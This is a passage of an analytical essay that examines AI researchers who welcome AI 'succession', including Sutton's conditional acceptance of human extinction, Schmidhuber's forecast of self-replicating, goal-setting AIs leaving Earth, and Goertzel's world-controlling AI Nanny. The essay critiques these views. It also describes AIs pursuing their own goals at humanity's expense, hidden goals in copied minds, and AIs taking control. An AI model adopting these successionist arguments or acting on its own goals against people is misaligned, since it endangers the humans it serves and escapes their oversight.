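Sutton still held the view in 2026. On 10 February he gave his talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, at an event about AI in science. In the abstract, he repeated his Shanghai appeal to courage, pride and adventure almost word for word. The only difference is that one claim is slightly softer. In Singapore he had declared that AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, but in the abstract he wrote that it "can be viewed as" such a step. One phrase in an abstract doesn't show that he had developed doubts, especially as his recommendation hadn't changed.

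Sutton's lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 May was about how to build superintelligence. He described an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets itself small problems, learns a way of behaving that solves each one, and learns what tends to happen when it behaves that way. He illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), a report in the student newspaper The Tech, doesn't mention succession. This is weak evidence about his views, since a lecturer with an hour to explain a new architecture may well leave the subject out.

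Sutton addressed the subject more directly in an interview the same year. By then he had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents of the kind he described at MIT. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the host Alfred Lin asked what would happen if everything went right for Oak Lab, and whether humans would become irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said. He expected the world to become more exciting and interesting for humans, and thought that large language models were the ones at risk.

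Earlier in the conversation, he said he had talked to his hosts that day about investing, so he had some reason to be reassuring. But he had been talking about peaceful coexistence since at least the Toronto conference, when he had no company to finance.

### The four stages and the age of design

Sutton explained his picture of cosmic history most fully to Patel. He first gave a human reason to feel good about AI. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, he said, and understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He then asked Patel to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe.

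Sutton sees four great stages. In the first, dust gathers into stars. In the second, the stars make planets, and in the third, the planets give rise to life. In the fourth, which is happening now, living things give rise to designed entities. Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring about this fourth stage.

Sutton distinguishes the last two stages by how new things come into existence. Life works by replication, by which he means making copies of something without really understanding it. Two parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, so they can't choose to give her a better memory or a quicker grasp of geometry. A person who designs a pump, by contrast, knows what each part is for and can quickly replace a valve with a better one. Sutton expects that once researchers understand intelligence, they will likewise be able to change it in ways, and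 at speeds, that replication doesn't allow.

In Sutton's view, AI would mark a new stage because, unlike the buildings and machines people have long designed, it could itself design things. AIs could then design other AIs, and Sutton thinks everything might eventually come about through design and construction, without replication. This is the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but Good valued it for what a docile machine could do for people, while Sutton values it as an event in the history of the universe.

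The contrast depends on the designers understanding what they have made, and Sutton's research gives some reason to doubt that they will. He told his MIT audience that the core of an intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code. Everything specific to the world, including the concepts the agent thinks with, would come from its experience. Its designers could understand all of the code and still have little idea what the agent believed after ten years of use.

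Sutton also argues that no agent can fully model another mind as complex as its own, which is one reason he thinks agents must keep learning. If he is right, people would be even less able to model a more complex one. They would understand how the successor learns, which is more than parents understand about a baby, but they might know no more about what it had learned than parents know about what their grown child has learned.

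Copying also might not go away. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody will need to train every robot from scratch, because robots will be digital and people can copy one that has already learned a lot. He had also wondered aloud to Patel whether an AI should use extra computing power to make itself more capable or to send a copy of itself to the other side of the planet to learn about something new and report back.

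Sutton worried that a mind that took in everything its copy had learned, about Indonesia for instance, might also take in viruses or hidden goals that could change or destroy it. A mind that has to guard against hidden goals in its copy evidently doesn't understand that copy very well. Sutton would therefore have trouble arguing that this isn't replication as he defines it, on the grounds that someone understands the thing being copied.

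The four stages also leave open what happens to people. Stars continued to exist after planets formed, and life still needs both. If the fourth stage resembles the earlier ones, humans could continue alongside the machines, and perhaps the machines would depend on them. Within the third stage, however, newer species have often driven out older ones, and AIs might do the same to humans.

Frank Landymore, in *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, argues that stories like this one contradict themselves by treating humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that it has an important part to play in the cosmos. These two claims are compatible, because something can be essential to a process and still be discarded afterward, as scaffolding is when a building is finished. But people who hear Sutton's account will naturally want to know whether humanity would be discarded or remain part of what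 comes next, and his stages don't specify which.

Sutton told Patel that it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found this puzzling, because people feel so strongly about the matter that it hardly seems like a choice. People can choose what to call the AIs and how to feel about them, but this won't affect whether the AIs let them live.

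### Does Sutton accept human extinction?

Richard Sutton endorses AI succession under some conditions. The clearest evidence is Price's essay, which The Wall Street Journal published in October 2025. Sutton had compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with it if the AIs came to dislike having humans around and decided to wipe them out.

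Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. He thought humans were the most interesting part of the universe at the moment, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought it would be OK. Slashdot and Landymore reproduce the answer.

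The "if" matters because Sutton didn't say that humans are holding the universe back, or that he expects them to. Taken literally, his condition would be very hard to meet. The earth is a tiny part of the universe, so machines that wanted to do something magnificent could do it almost anywhere else. It isn't obvious how people on one planet could prevent the best possible universe, unless they used weapons or laws to stop the AIs from leaving.

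But Price had asked about AIs that disliked humans, not about that case, and their dislike wouldn't show that humans were holding anyone back. Sutton answered an easier question than Price's. He may assume that minds so much more intelligent than ours would destroy us only for a good reason. If so, his answer depends heavily on an assumption he didn't defend in it.

Sutton's remarks on coexistence suggest that he does not favour extermination. In Singapore he said that calls for centralised control could divide actors who are well able to live together in peace. NUS News quotes him as wanting to create "a world in which AI sees that cooperation is the natural thing to do". In Shanghai he said that the flourishing of both AI and humans could come from decentralised cooperation. He had also told Patel that change should be voluntary, which extermination would not be.

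These statements are compatible if Sutton was only reasoning through a hypothetical question. Philosophers often do this, and may say it would be right to push a man off a bridge in an imagined case without wanting to push anyone. Given how often Sutton brings up cooperation, this is probably the fairest reading of his answer to Price.

Humanity could also end without any killing. People might gradually enhance themselves until no ordinary humans were left, or copy their minds into machines and stop having children. "Meat humans" would then be extinct, though every step could have been voluntary. Sutton's remark to Lovely that biological extinction isn't the point sounds much less alarming if he meant something like this. But this reading can't explain his 2015 question, which was about AI killing everyone.

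Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of Sutton's sharpest critics, defends him against the charge of wanting people dead. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a response to Sutton's paper with Silver, Byrnes suggests that Sutton imagines humanity has only two options. It can build superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to human extinction, or set up a worldwide dictatorship to prevent anyone from ever building it. Someone who believed this might choose the first option and still regard extinction as one of its drawbacks.

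That would explain how Sutton can call extinction a likely part of the future he hopes for while denying that he is "arguing in favor of human extinction". Byrnes concludes that Sutton is deeply wrong about many things but isn't "omnicidal per se", meaning that he doesn't want everyone to die.

Byrnes says only that this explanation would work if Sutton really believes in something like those two options. There is decent evidence that he does: Sutton has repeatedly presented central control as the alternative to letting AI develop freely, and he warned in Singapore that central authorities could become authoritarian. Byrnes calls the choice "an outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also build superintelligence and try to make sure that it cares about them.

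Byrnes's interpretation is less helpful on how much extinction would matter to Sutton. An engineer who wants to build a dam may sincerely hope that it doesn't flood a nearby village, but the villagers would still want to know how many of them he would be prepared to lose. If he told them there is nothing sacred about villages, they would have little reason to feel reassured. Byrnes was writing six months before the Journal published Sutton's answers. Those answers are consistent with Byrnes's view that Sutton sees extinction as a loss, but they suggest that Sutton sees it as a smaller loss than most people would.

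Sutton also discourages the question by pointing out that the AIs people fear have not been built. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked his audience whether AIs are really threatening us, given that "they don't even exist yet", and suggested that people may be treating AI as a frightening stranger and assuming the worst. Byrnes replies that people can work out how a machine would behave before it exists, and that Sutton does this in his paper with Silver. Sutton's argument would also count against his own optimism, since it would be just as premature to call these machines an unalloyed good.

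Sutton never recommends killing anyone in these statements, nor does he wish for people to die. He hopes that humans and AIs will live together, but he would accept the end of humanity if he were convinced that something better depended on it. He differs from colleagues who worry about extinction mainly because he doesn't regard the possibility as a reason to hold back.

### Prediction, evaluation and recommendation

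Of the three claims, Sutton makes the prediction most consistently. He has said in Singapore, in Shanghai and to Patel that the arrival of AI, or succession itself, is inevitable, and he told Patel that his four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen". But the prediction would also come true if enhanced humans ended up in charge. Someone who dreads the end of humanity might be quite content with a future run by smarter descendants with implants.

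His evaluation has been less consistent. In June 2025 he called the outcome an unalloyed good, but in September he told Patel that succession could turn out well, less well or badly. The two statements conflict as worded, because an unalloyed good can't turn out badly. He might mean that the step from replication to design is good in itself, whatever happens to the people who live through it. In that case he is judging from the point of view of the universe, and people who are asked to feel proud may first want to know how succession would turn out for them.

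Sutton told people in 2023 not to resist succession, and since 2025 he has asked them to embrace AI. He is also trying to build the kind of intelligence that he expects to take over, so he acts on the stronger version of the recommendation, that people should help bring succession about. He told Patel that it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants, and that people should attend to their own local goals. His work is hard to reconcile with that advice, because a company that created superintelligence would affect everyone's future, including that of people who had asked the company not to create it.

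The prediction and the recommendation are also in tension. If succession will happen whatever anyone does, calls for central control can't prevent it, and Sutton had less reason to urge his audience in Singapore to resist them. He may think such control would do harm even if it failed to prevent succession. But his four-step argument starts from the claim that no government or organisation can speak and act for all of humanity, so a strong enough agreement between governments would undermine it. He seems to use "inevitable" to mean that succession will happen unless someone gains the power to stop it. Rifat reports that the speakers in Toronto agreed on a similar point, that individual decisions can affect the course of technology even when it appears to follow a fixed path.

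Inevitability is even harder to reconcile with consent. Many people do not want AIs to take humanity's place. If it happens anyway, somebody will have imposed it on them, and Sutton told Patel that change should not be imposed. He could drop the consent requirement or treat it as a hope about how succession will go for most people. He could also say that it forbids succession until people agree, but then he would have to accept that they might refuse.

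Sutton told Price that human extinction would be acceptable if humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. A last difficulty is that somebody would have to judge which universe is best before anyone could know whether that condition had been met. Yet when Patel proposed giving AIs good values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. Patel didn't think so, and Sutton had just warned that people who want different futures for the world will end up in conflict.

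## What does Jürgen Schmidhuber expect, and does he welcome it?

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who, with his students, developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of neural network that Google and Apple put into billions of phones. Like Sutton, he regards AI as the next step in the history of the universe. He expects nearly all AIs to leave the earth and people to carry on here with their own affairs, two outcomes that Sutton's four stages don't address.

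Schmidhuber has believed this for a long time. As a teenager in the 1970s, he decided to build an artificial scientist much smarter than himself and then retire. He recalled in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that his mother told him he was crazy, and that his fellow students later agreed.

### From the earth to the galaxy

Schmidhuber set out his view most fully in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay written for a Berlin science conference. The essay starts with AIs that invent their own goals. His lab has built small systems that make up their own experiments, much as a baby does with toys, and he expects far more capable ones to follow. In a 2024 talk, he argued that an AI that can't invent its own goals will never become as smart as one that can. If he is right, anyone who wants the most capable AI has a reason to stop telling it what to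 do. The success of language models, which learn largely from human writing and mostly follow instructions, is some evidence against his claim.

He based his timeline on the price of computing, which he estimates has fallen tenfold every five years since 1941. The largest LSTMs in 2017 had about a billion connections, and the human cortex has at least 100,000 times as many. Closing that gap would take five tenfold improvements, or 25 years, which gives a date of about 2042.

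Smart AIs would then notice that the earth is a poor place to look for resources. It receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and most of the matter in the solar system is elsewhere too. Space is hostile to humans but suits robots. Schmidhuber therefore expects AIs to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter.

At a conference in 2016, he predicted trillions of these factories by 2050. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he said AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. The headline wrongly dates the colonisation to the 2050s.

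The 2050 date looks very unlikely. Growing from one factory to two trillion takes about 41 doublings. If the first factory had opened at the start of 2026, the number of factories would have to double every seven months. If the first one opens in 2040, the number would have to double every three months, and a spacecraft can take years to reach the belt.

In Tian Siqi's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), an interview for the Chinese outlet Jazzyear, Schmidhuber explained why such a factory is so hard to build. No 3D printer can make a complete copy of itself, he said, because it needs other machines to mine and refine its materials, and many people to manage and repair those machines. Only a whole society of machines could copy itself without human help. He thinks companies will be under enormous pressure to create one, because its owners would become very rich.

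His estimates of how long AIs will take to spread through the galaxy vary more, but they are less important. The essay gives a few hundred thousand years, while Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017) quotes him as saying a couple of million. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the shorter time would require AIs to expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the longer one at only a few per cent of it. AIs could travel as radio signals, but something slower would first have to carry the receivers.

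Schmidhuber imagines trillions of different AIs competing and cooperating in niches that quickly appear and vanish, with no single AI in charge. He thinks people who joined them by copying their minds into computers, as Moravec proposed, would have to change beyond recognition to keep up. He concludes that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK."

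Schmidhuber expects people on earth to live much as they do now. In a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in 2018, he said that less than 10% of the population does work the species needs to survive, such as farming and building houses. Everyone else has a job that somebody invented, usually one that involves dealing with other people, and he expects people to keep inventing such jobs.

### Artificial curiosity

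Schmidhuber bases his claims about what these AIs would care about on his theory of curiosity. In 1990 he described a system with two neural networks, an actor and a predictor. The predictor predicts the consequences of the actor's choices, and the actor gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. This drives the actor towards things the system doesn't yet understand. But it could also leave the actor stuck in front of a television showing static, because static is always unpredictable and the actor would keep getting rewards while the system learned nothing.

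Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, avoids this problem by rewarding progress instead of surprise. If a system can predict part of its data, it doesn't need to store that part, so better predictions allow shorter records. The reward for learning something is the number of bits it saves:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Both numbers refer to the same data. Schmidhuber gave Fridman the example of Johannes Kepler, who had long lists of planetary positions and found that he could replace most of them with ellipses. Isaac Newton then found that the same law describes the motion of planets and falling apples, which saved even more bits.

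Suppose an AI has three recordings, one of static, one of a blank wall and one of falling apples. On the first day it learns that all the apples accelerate at the same rate. On the second day it learns to allow for air resistance, and on the third day it finds nothing new.

| Recording | Bits at first | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
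| Blank wall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Falling apples | 1,000 | 400 | 350 | 350 | 650 |

The AI's reward for the apples is 600 on the first day, 50 on the second and nothing on the third. It gets no reward for the static, which has no pattern to find, or for the wall, whose pattern it had already found. The rewards from a recording can never add up to more than its original length, so every recording eventually becomes boring. Filming more apples won't bring more reward unless they do something new.

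Schmidhuber expects that AIs will at first want to understand life, especially the civilisation that produced them. Once they do, he told Fridman, they will lose interest, as people do with things they understand. They will then find other AIs more interesting, presumably because those will be harder to predict. He described the result for humans as a sort of "protection through lack of interest".

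### How his statements have changed

Schmidhuber's forecast has hardly changed. He told Tian that he had been saying the same thing since the 1970s and that the only difference was that more people were listening. In a May 2026 lecture in Rovinj, Croatia, he again described self-replicating machines and suggested that humanity might be only the beginning of the evolution of intelligence, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). The idea that AIs will take an interest in life isn't new either. A Hungarian article about him from around 2016 is titled *Az intelligens robotokat lenyűgözi majd az élet* ("Intelligent robots will be fascinated by life").

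He now talks more about what has to happen on earth first. In 2016 he gave a date for such machines in the asteroid belt, but in 2024 he told Tian only that they would "soon" exist there. He also stressed that AI was still much worse at physical work than at work behind a screen, and advised a twelve-year-old at his 2024 talk not to neglect manual skills. He said that the near future would be centred on humans, and that AIs would go where people cannot follow only in the long run.

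His reassurances have become a little more cautious. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said he wasn't worried and that nobody else had reason to be. In June 2023, on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), he conceded that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". He still thought people exaggerated the danger, and he suspected that some signatories of open letters about it were seeking attention.

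He had expressed a stronger doubt years earlier in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from around 2011. There he put the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out at "Low for the next few months." He also quoted one of his own papers, in which he wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their AIs many different goals that often conflict with human goals. In his view, the AIs whose goals best help them to multiply will become dominant, and the survivors will decide afterwards which values were good.

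One reader of the interview was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't concluded that nobody should publish such a recipe. He was most reassuring in 2017, and his later admission that nobody can guarantee safety is closer to what he had written before then.

### Would the AIs leave people alone?

Schmidhuber usually explains what he expects by drawing comparisons to animals. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs, and that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another. He also says that people are much smarter than ants and don't care about them, but don't set out to kill them, and that ants still far outnumber humans.

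The comparison with ants is not very comforting. A builder can pour a foundation over an anthill without hating ants, because he wants a house there and doesn't care enough about them to build it elsewhere. Ants survive this treatment as a group because they are much smaller, more numerous and quicker to breed than humans. Frogs are an even worse example for Schmidhuber, since about two in five amphibian species are now in danger of extinction, largely because people have destroyed their habitats.

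In a 2017 interview, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals. He said no, but admitted that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. If he thinks AIs will regard us roughly as we regard frogs, he needs some reason to think they will be more careful than humans have been.

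Schmidhuber told The Hindu that people should fear those who share their goals and have to fight over them, which is why man's worst enemy is man. He expects AIs to have different goals, and so not much to fight us about. But beings with different goals can still need the same land or energy, as when farmers wanted the grassland that bison lived on. An AI will still need electricity after it has learned all it wants to know about people. Schmidhuber himself told Deutsche Telekom that robots get hungry too, because they have to keep their batteries charged.

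Schmidhuber's better argument is that space has far more resources than Earth, so AIs would not fight over the ones here. If they could move to the asteroid belt immediately, they might well have little reason to bother people.

However, the AIs would have to start from the earth, where people are already using the mines, power stations, chip factories and launch sites that the AIs would need for the journey. They couldn't use the sunlight in space, a billion times more than the earth receives, until they got there. Schmidhuber also expects machine society to grow very quickly, which might shorten this stage but would make it more intense, and AIs in a hurry to leave could do a lot of damage first.

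A second problem could arise long afterwards if AIs built enough solar collectors around the sun to capture nearly all its light, because the earth would freeze. By Schmidhuber's figures, the earth's share is less than a billionth of that light, so even a very slight concern for humans would be enough for AIs to spare it. This is a fairly strong point in his favour, but it requires the AIs to have that concern, and he expects them to lose interest in humans, much as people rarely spare anthills even when they easily could.

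Schmidhuber also believes that AIs will want to protect life while it still fascinates them. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), the host's description of a podcast interview with him, describes these AIs as scientists fascinated by their own origins. His theory of curiosity only partly supports this belief. Under that theory, an AI gets a reward for learning about people whether or not they benefit, much as scientists who are fascinated by mice still run experiments that harm them.

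An interest in history wouldn't necessarily require living humans either. Historians study the Romans through ruins and manuscripts. A curious AI might still want to keep some people around because, unlike archives, they can answer questions and keep doing new things, but it's less clear that it would want to keep all eight billion.

By Schmidhuber's own theory, the protection would also end once the AIs understood life. The smartest AIs might lose interest soonest, because they learn fastest. People would then have to rely on the AIs' indifference, which has the problems already described. Life may be complicated enough to hold the AIs' attention for centuries, but Schmidhuber hasn't given an estimate.

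What happens to people also depends heavily on which AIs stay on Earth. Schmidhuber wrote in the Scientific American essay that most AIs would go to space, but some would remain interested in life. The ones that leave won't matter much to people on Earth. The others will stay because they want something here, and with trillions of AIs pursuing all kinds of goals, it would be surprising if all those that stayed wanted something harmless.

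But a single dominant AI would have no equals to be interested in. A reader of the 2011 interview saw a contradiction in Schmidhuber's views, since he thought an AI could well improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days, yet didn't expect the first one to take over. Another reader replied that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into practical obstacles. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that trillions of AIs are more likely than one.

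Schmidhuber has some replies that don't depend on what AIs find interesting. His main one is that companies want to sell AI and people will buy only what they think is good for them, so there is "a tremendous bias" towards AI that benefits humans. In his 2024 talk he estimated that 95% of AI research is about making human lives easier and 5% is about weapons. This is a good reason to expect useful products, but a much weaker reason to trust AIs that have stopped being products and set their own goals, which are the ones he expects to colonise the galaxy. He also expects commercial pressure to produce self-replicating machines.

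He also compares making AI safe to bringing up children. When Tian suggested that people might have no room for error with very capable AI, Schmidhuber replied that this was like refusing to have children in case one became a serial killer. He said that a friendly and rational education makes a good outcome much more likely. But the rest of society can usually stop a serial killer, because he is no more powerful than other people. Schmidhuber had already told The Hindu that nobody can prove that children will always do the right thing, "especially if they are smarter than the parents".

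Schmidhuber's remaining reply is that hydrogen bombs are worse, because they could wipe out civilisation within two hours without any AI. He may be right about the present, but a person can worry about both. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the harm could be so large. Bengio wasn't replying to Schmidhuber, but his argument applies to anyone who sees no reason to worry because the risk is low.

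AIs might still leave people alone. Schmidhuber has shown that they could get far more resources elsewhere and would lose very little by sparing the earth, but not that they would choose to spare it. His theory of curiosity makes it harder to see why they would go on caring about people.

### Does he endorse succession?

Some of Schmidhuber's remarks only counsel acceptance, such as "But that's OK", which people also say about outcomes they didn't want. When he told a conference in June 2017 that humans would not stay "the crown of creation", he was making a forecast that somebody who hated the idea could also make.

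But in the same speech, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said people could feel beauty in being part of a grander process and called it a privilege to contribute to it. He told Deutsche Telekom that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him, because he found the work exciting and believed it was the natural next step for mankind. He said people should be "delighted" to take part.

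Schmidhuber has not retracted this view. When an audience member at the 2024 talk asked about his greatest hope for AI, he first talked about medicine and translation, then said his long-term hope is that AI will expand and "make the entire cosmos intelligent". Calling this a hope indicates that he welcomes it and is not merely resigned to it.

Schmidhuber therefore endorses succession, since he expects it to happen and thinks it would be good. He says little about why it would be good. His usual reason is that the universe would reach a higher level of complexity, but greater complexity is not always an improvement.

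Schmidhuber mostly tells people that they can't prevent succession, whereas Sutton tells them not to resist it. On MLST, Schmidhuber said that AI "cannot be stopped but it can be channeled" in a way that is good for humankind, and he supported alignment research but doubted how much it could guarantee. He is also helping to bring succession about. In September 2026 he became chief scientific advisor to a Tokyo company, where he will help guide a laboratory for self-improving AI, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026).

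Schmidhuber doesn't endorse human extinction and denies that it will happen. Sutton has said under what condition he would accept it, but Schmidhuber's denial leaves open whether he would still be delighted if he turned out to be wrong about the AIs' indifference. He came closest to answering when he suggested to Fridman that humans might be the first intelligent beings in our part of the universe. That would make us much more important, he said, because a nuclear war might then affect the development of the entire universe. This is a reason to keep humanity alive until it has built its successors, but it doesn't apply once those successors have left.

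## Which other AI scientists have said similar things?

Few AI scientists have welcomed succession as openly as Sutton and Schmidhuber. Critics and journalists often name others alongside them, but some of these people expect machines to take over without welcoming it, and some hope for something that only resembles succession.

### Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who worked at Google's parent company on quantum machine learning, the attempt to run learning systems on quantum computers. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He wrote under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos until Forbes revealed his name in December 2023. According to Vox, he has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain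 tissue or silicon.

Taken alone, that line is weaker than it sounds, because Verdon might not care what minds are made of and still want everyone now alive to survive.

In other statements he goes further, describing e/acc as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Samuel takes this to mean helping the universe along even at humanity's expense.

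Verdon bases this faith on physics. The physicist Jeremy England has argued that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs and disperses more of that energy. Verdon extends this to markets, civilisations and AI, which use more energy as they grow. But England was describing how matter behaves. Hurricanes disperse an enormous amount of heat, and that doesn't give anyone a duty to encourage them, so Verdon needs a separate reason to think that this tendency is good.

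He belongs on the list because he approves of succession and recommends hurrying towards it. He also has a commercial interest in acceleration, since he runs a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers, but that has no bearing on whether he is right.

### Michael Druggan and the torch

In 2025 Michael Druggan, a mathematician then working at Elon Musk's company xAI, got into an argument on X about whether humans would survive superintelligence. He thought it would be fine if they didn't, because humanity could "pass the torch" to the most intelligent species in the known universe. When somebody answered that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan called this selfish.

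A parent who wants her child to live usually wants it for the child's sake, so "selfish" is the wrong word. Druggan could more fairly have called her partial, but then he would have needed to explain why it is wrong to be partial to one's children.

He has also given a milder version of his view, writing that in his ideal future humans live peacefully alongside superintelligence. He doesn't consider extinction an upside in itself, but he thinks superintelligence is so valuable that the risk is worth taking.

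Many people who work on AI accept some risk for the sake of benefits such as a cure for cancer. Those benefits would be lost if AI killed everyone, but Druggan would still get the superintelligence, which is most of what he wanted. He can therefore accept a much higher chance of extinction than someone who wants AI to cure cancer.

Druggan is far less eminent than Sutton, but he shows that the view has reached staff at a leading AI company. Others in the industry may share it. According to Vox, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium on worthy successors, although attending doesn't show that they agreed.

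### Ben Goertzel's two-stage handover

Ben Goertzel helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which means AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. He worked with Hugo de Garis on artificial brains in China. Both use the word "Cosmist", but Goertzel expects a much friendlier future than de Garis does.

Goertzel's book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) includes ten convictions, written mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco. The first is that humans will merge with technology to a rapidly increasing extent. Some people will stay human, with many more options than now, while others will grow into minds far beyond the human range. Goertzel welcomes this future. It counts as succession because the leading minds would no longer be human, though nobody would have to die.

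Two years later, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he considered a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building something more dangerous. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a large number of robots. Its designers would keep it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose, and require it to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

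This would delay succession and set a date for it. People would give up a great deal of control when they switched the Nanny on, and at the end of its term they would get a more powerful ruler instead of regaining that control.

Two of the rules could also conflict. If most people in the 199th year wanted to keep the Nanny, or to have no AI in charge at all, the Nanny would have to either miss its deadline or override the majority. Its programmers would have decided which before any of those people were born. Goertzel offered the plan as worth studying but didn't commit to it, so the manifesto is better evidence of what he wants.

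### Robin Hanson's descendants

Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec's forecasts in 1998, did AI research at Lockheed and NASA before turning to economics. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about a world run by "ems" (emulations), copies of human brains running on computers. Once a company can copy a good lawyer for less than a lawyer's salary, it will make as many copies as it needs. Competition between copies then pushes wages down to about the cost of the computer, which is far less than a person needs to buy food.

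Ordinary humans would have to retire and live on their investments while the em economy doubled every month or so. Anyone without investments would be in serious trouble. Moravec had also expected humanity to retire, but he wanted to pay for it by taxing robot companies.

Hanson wrote the book mainly as a forecast, and he tried to work out what an em world would be like before asking whether anyone should want it. He came closer to an evaluation in 2023, when he argued in essays on his blog Overcoming Bias that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. People worry that AIs will have different values from ours, but he argued that our biological descendants would eventually have different values too, just as our ancestors would have found many of our values appalling.

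Hanson has a point about values. Most people don't think medieval people should have been able to prevent the changes that led to today's world. But people who fear AI are often afraid that it will kill them, a risk that human descendants with different values rarely pose. Hanson thinks a sudden takeover by a single AI is unlikely, so his argument also depends on that forecast.

Hanson doesn't reject every precaution, and has suggested making AI developers carry insurance against the harm a runaway AI could do. He accepts AI descendants on roughly the same terms as any others, which falls a little short of welcoming them.

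### Jeff Hawkins and the knowledge that might outlive us

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded the brain research company Numenta, supports succession for an unusual reason. In the last chapters of *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he contrasts preserving human genes with preserving human knowledge. He argues that genes have no merit beyond being good at replicating, while our knowledge of the universe may exist nowhere else and losing it would matter.

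He therefore suggests planning for humanity's end as a person plans an estate. People could put an archive like Wikipedia on satellites orbiting the sun, where it might last for millions of years. They could also build intelligent machines to carry knowledge to places that humans will never reach.

An archive is useful only if someone reads it, and if humans were gone and no aliens turned up, only intelligent machines could. Anyone who shares Hawkins's priorities therefore has some reason to want such machines to outlast us. But he presents these ideas as options for discussion, and preparing for human extinction is compatible with wanting humans to survive.

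Hawkins also doesn't predict that machines will take over. He compares intelligence to a map, which can help someone reach a town but has no goals of its own. He argues that the desire to survive and dominate comes from older parts of the brain, which engineers don't need to copy. But companies now sell AI agents for their ability to pursue goals, so whether machines take over depends largely on the goals people give them. Hawkins shares the successionists' view of what is valuable but not their forecast, and he doesn't recommend that humans step aside.

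### Joscha Bach and the longest game

Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, is the hardest of these people to classify. He starts from pessimism about humanity. In *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, he compared people to swarming locusts. Humanity grew from a few hundred million farmers to several billion people with machines, and he doesn't see how it could keep this up. "Per default, our species is going to expire," he said. He found this less depressing than it sounds, because so few creatures get to live in comfort and die with dignity.

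The host, Michaël Trazzi, objected that a species can die out by default over millions of years without being in danger now. He asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die in the next fifty years from causes other than AI. Bach couldn't give a number. He also narrowed his claim, saying that technological civilisation was likely to end, but not necessarily the species.

People have little to lose by gambling on superintelligence if civilisation will collapse within a century anyway, but an enormous amount to lose if it could last another million years. Bach's argument works only in something like the first case, and he gave little evidence that we are in it. Trazzi thought that global warming, Bach's main example, justified only a small change in anyone's estimate.

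But Bach was fairly hopeful about AI itself. When Trazzi asked whether AGI would turn out well for humanity, Bach said he thought so, though he found it hard to make clear predictions. He imagined everyone having a private AI that could show them how a purchase or a business decision would affect the rest of the planet. People might then plan together for the long term, which he thinks they have barely tried to do since the Second World War. Someone who dreaded succession could share this hope for humans.

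Bach's idea of the "longest possible game" is closer to successionism. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, also from 2023, he used cancer to explain it. A tumour does well by growing faster than the cells around it, until it kills the body it depends on and usually dies too, so it has played a shorter game than the body was playing. Bach would like people to build agents that play the longest games possible, holding off decay as long as they can while doing interesting things.

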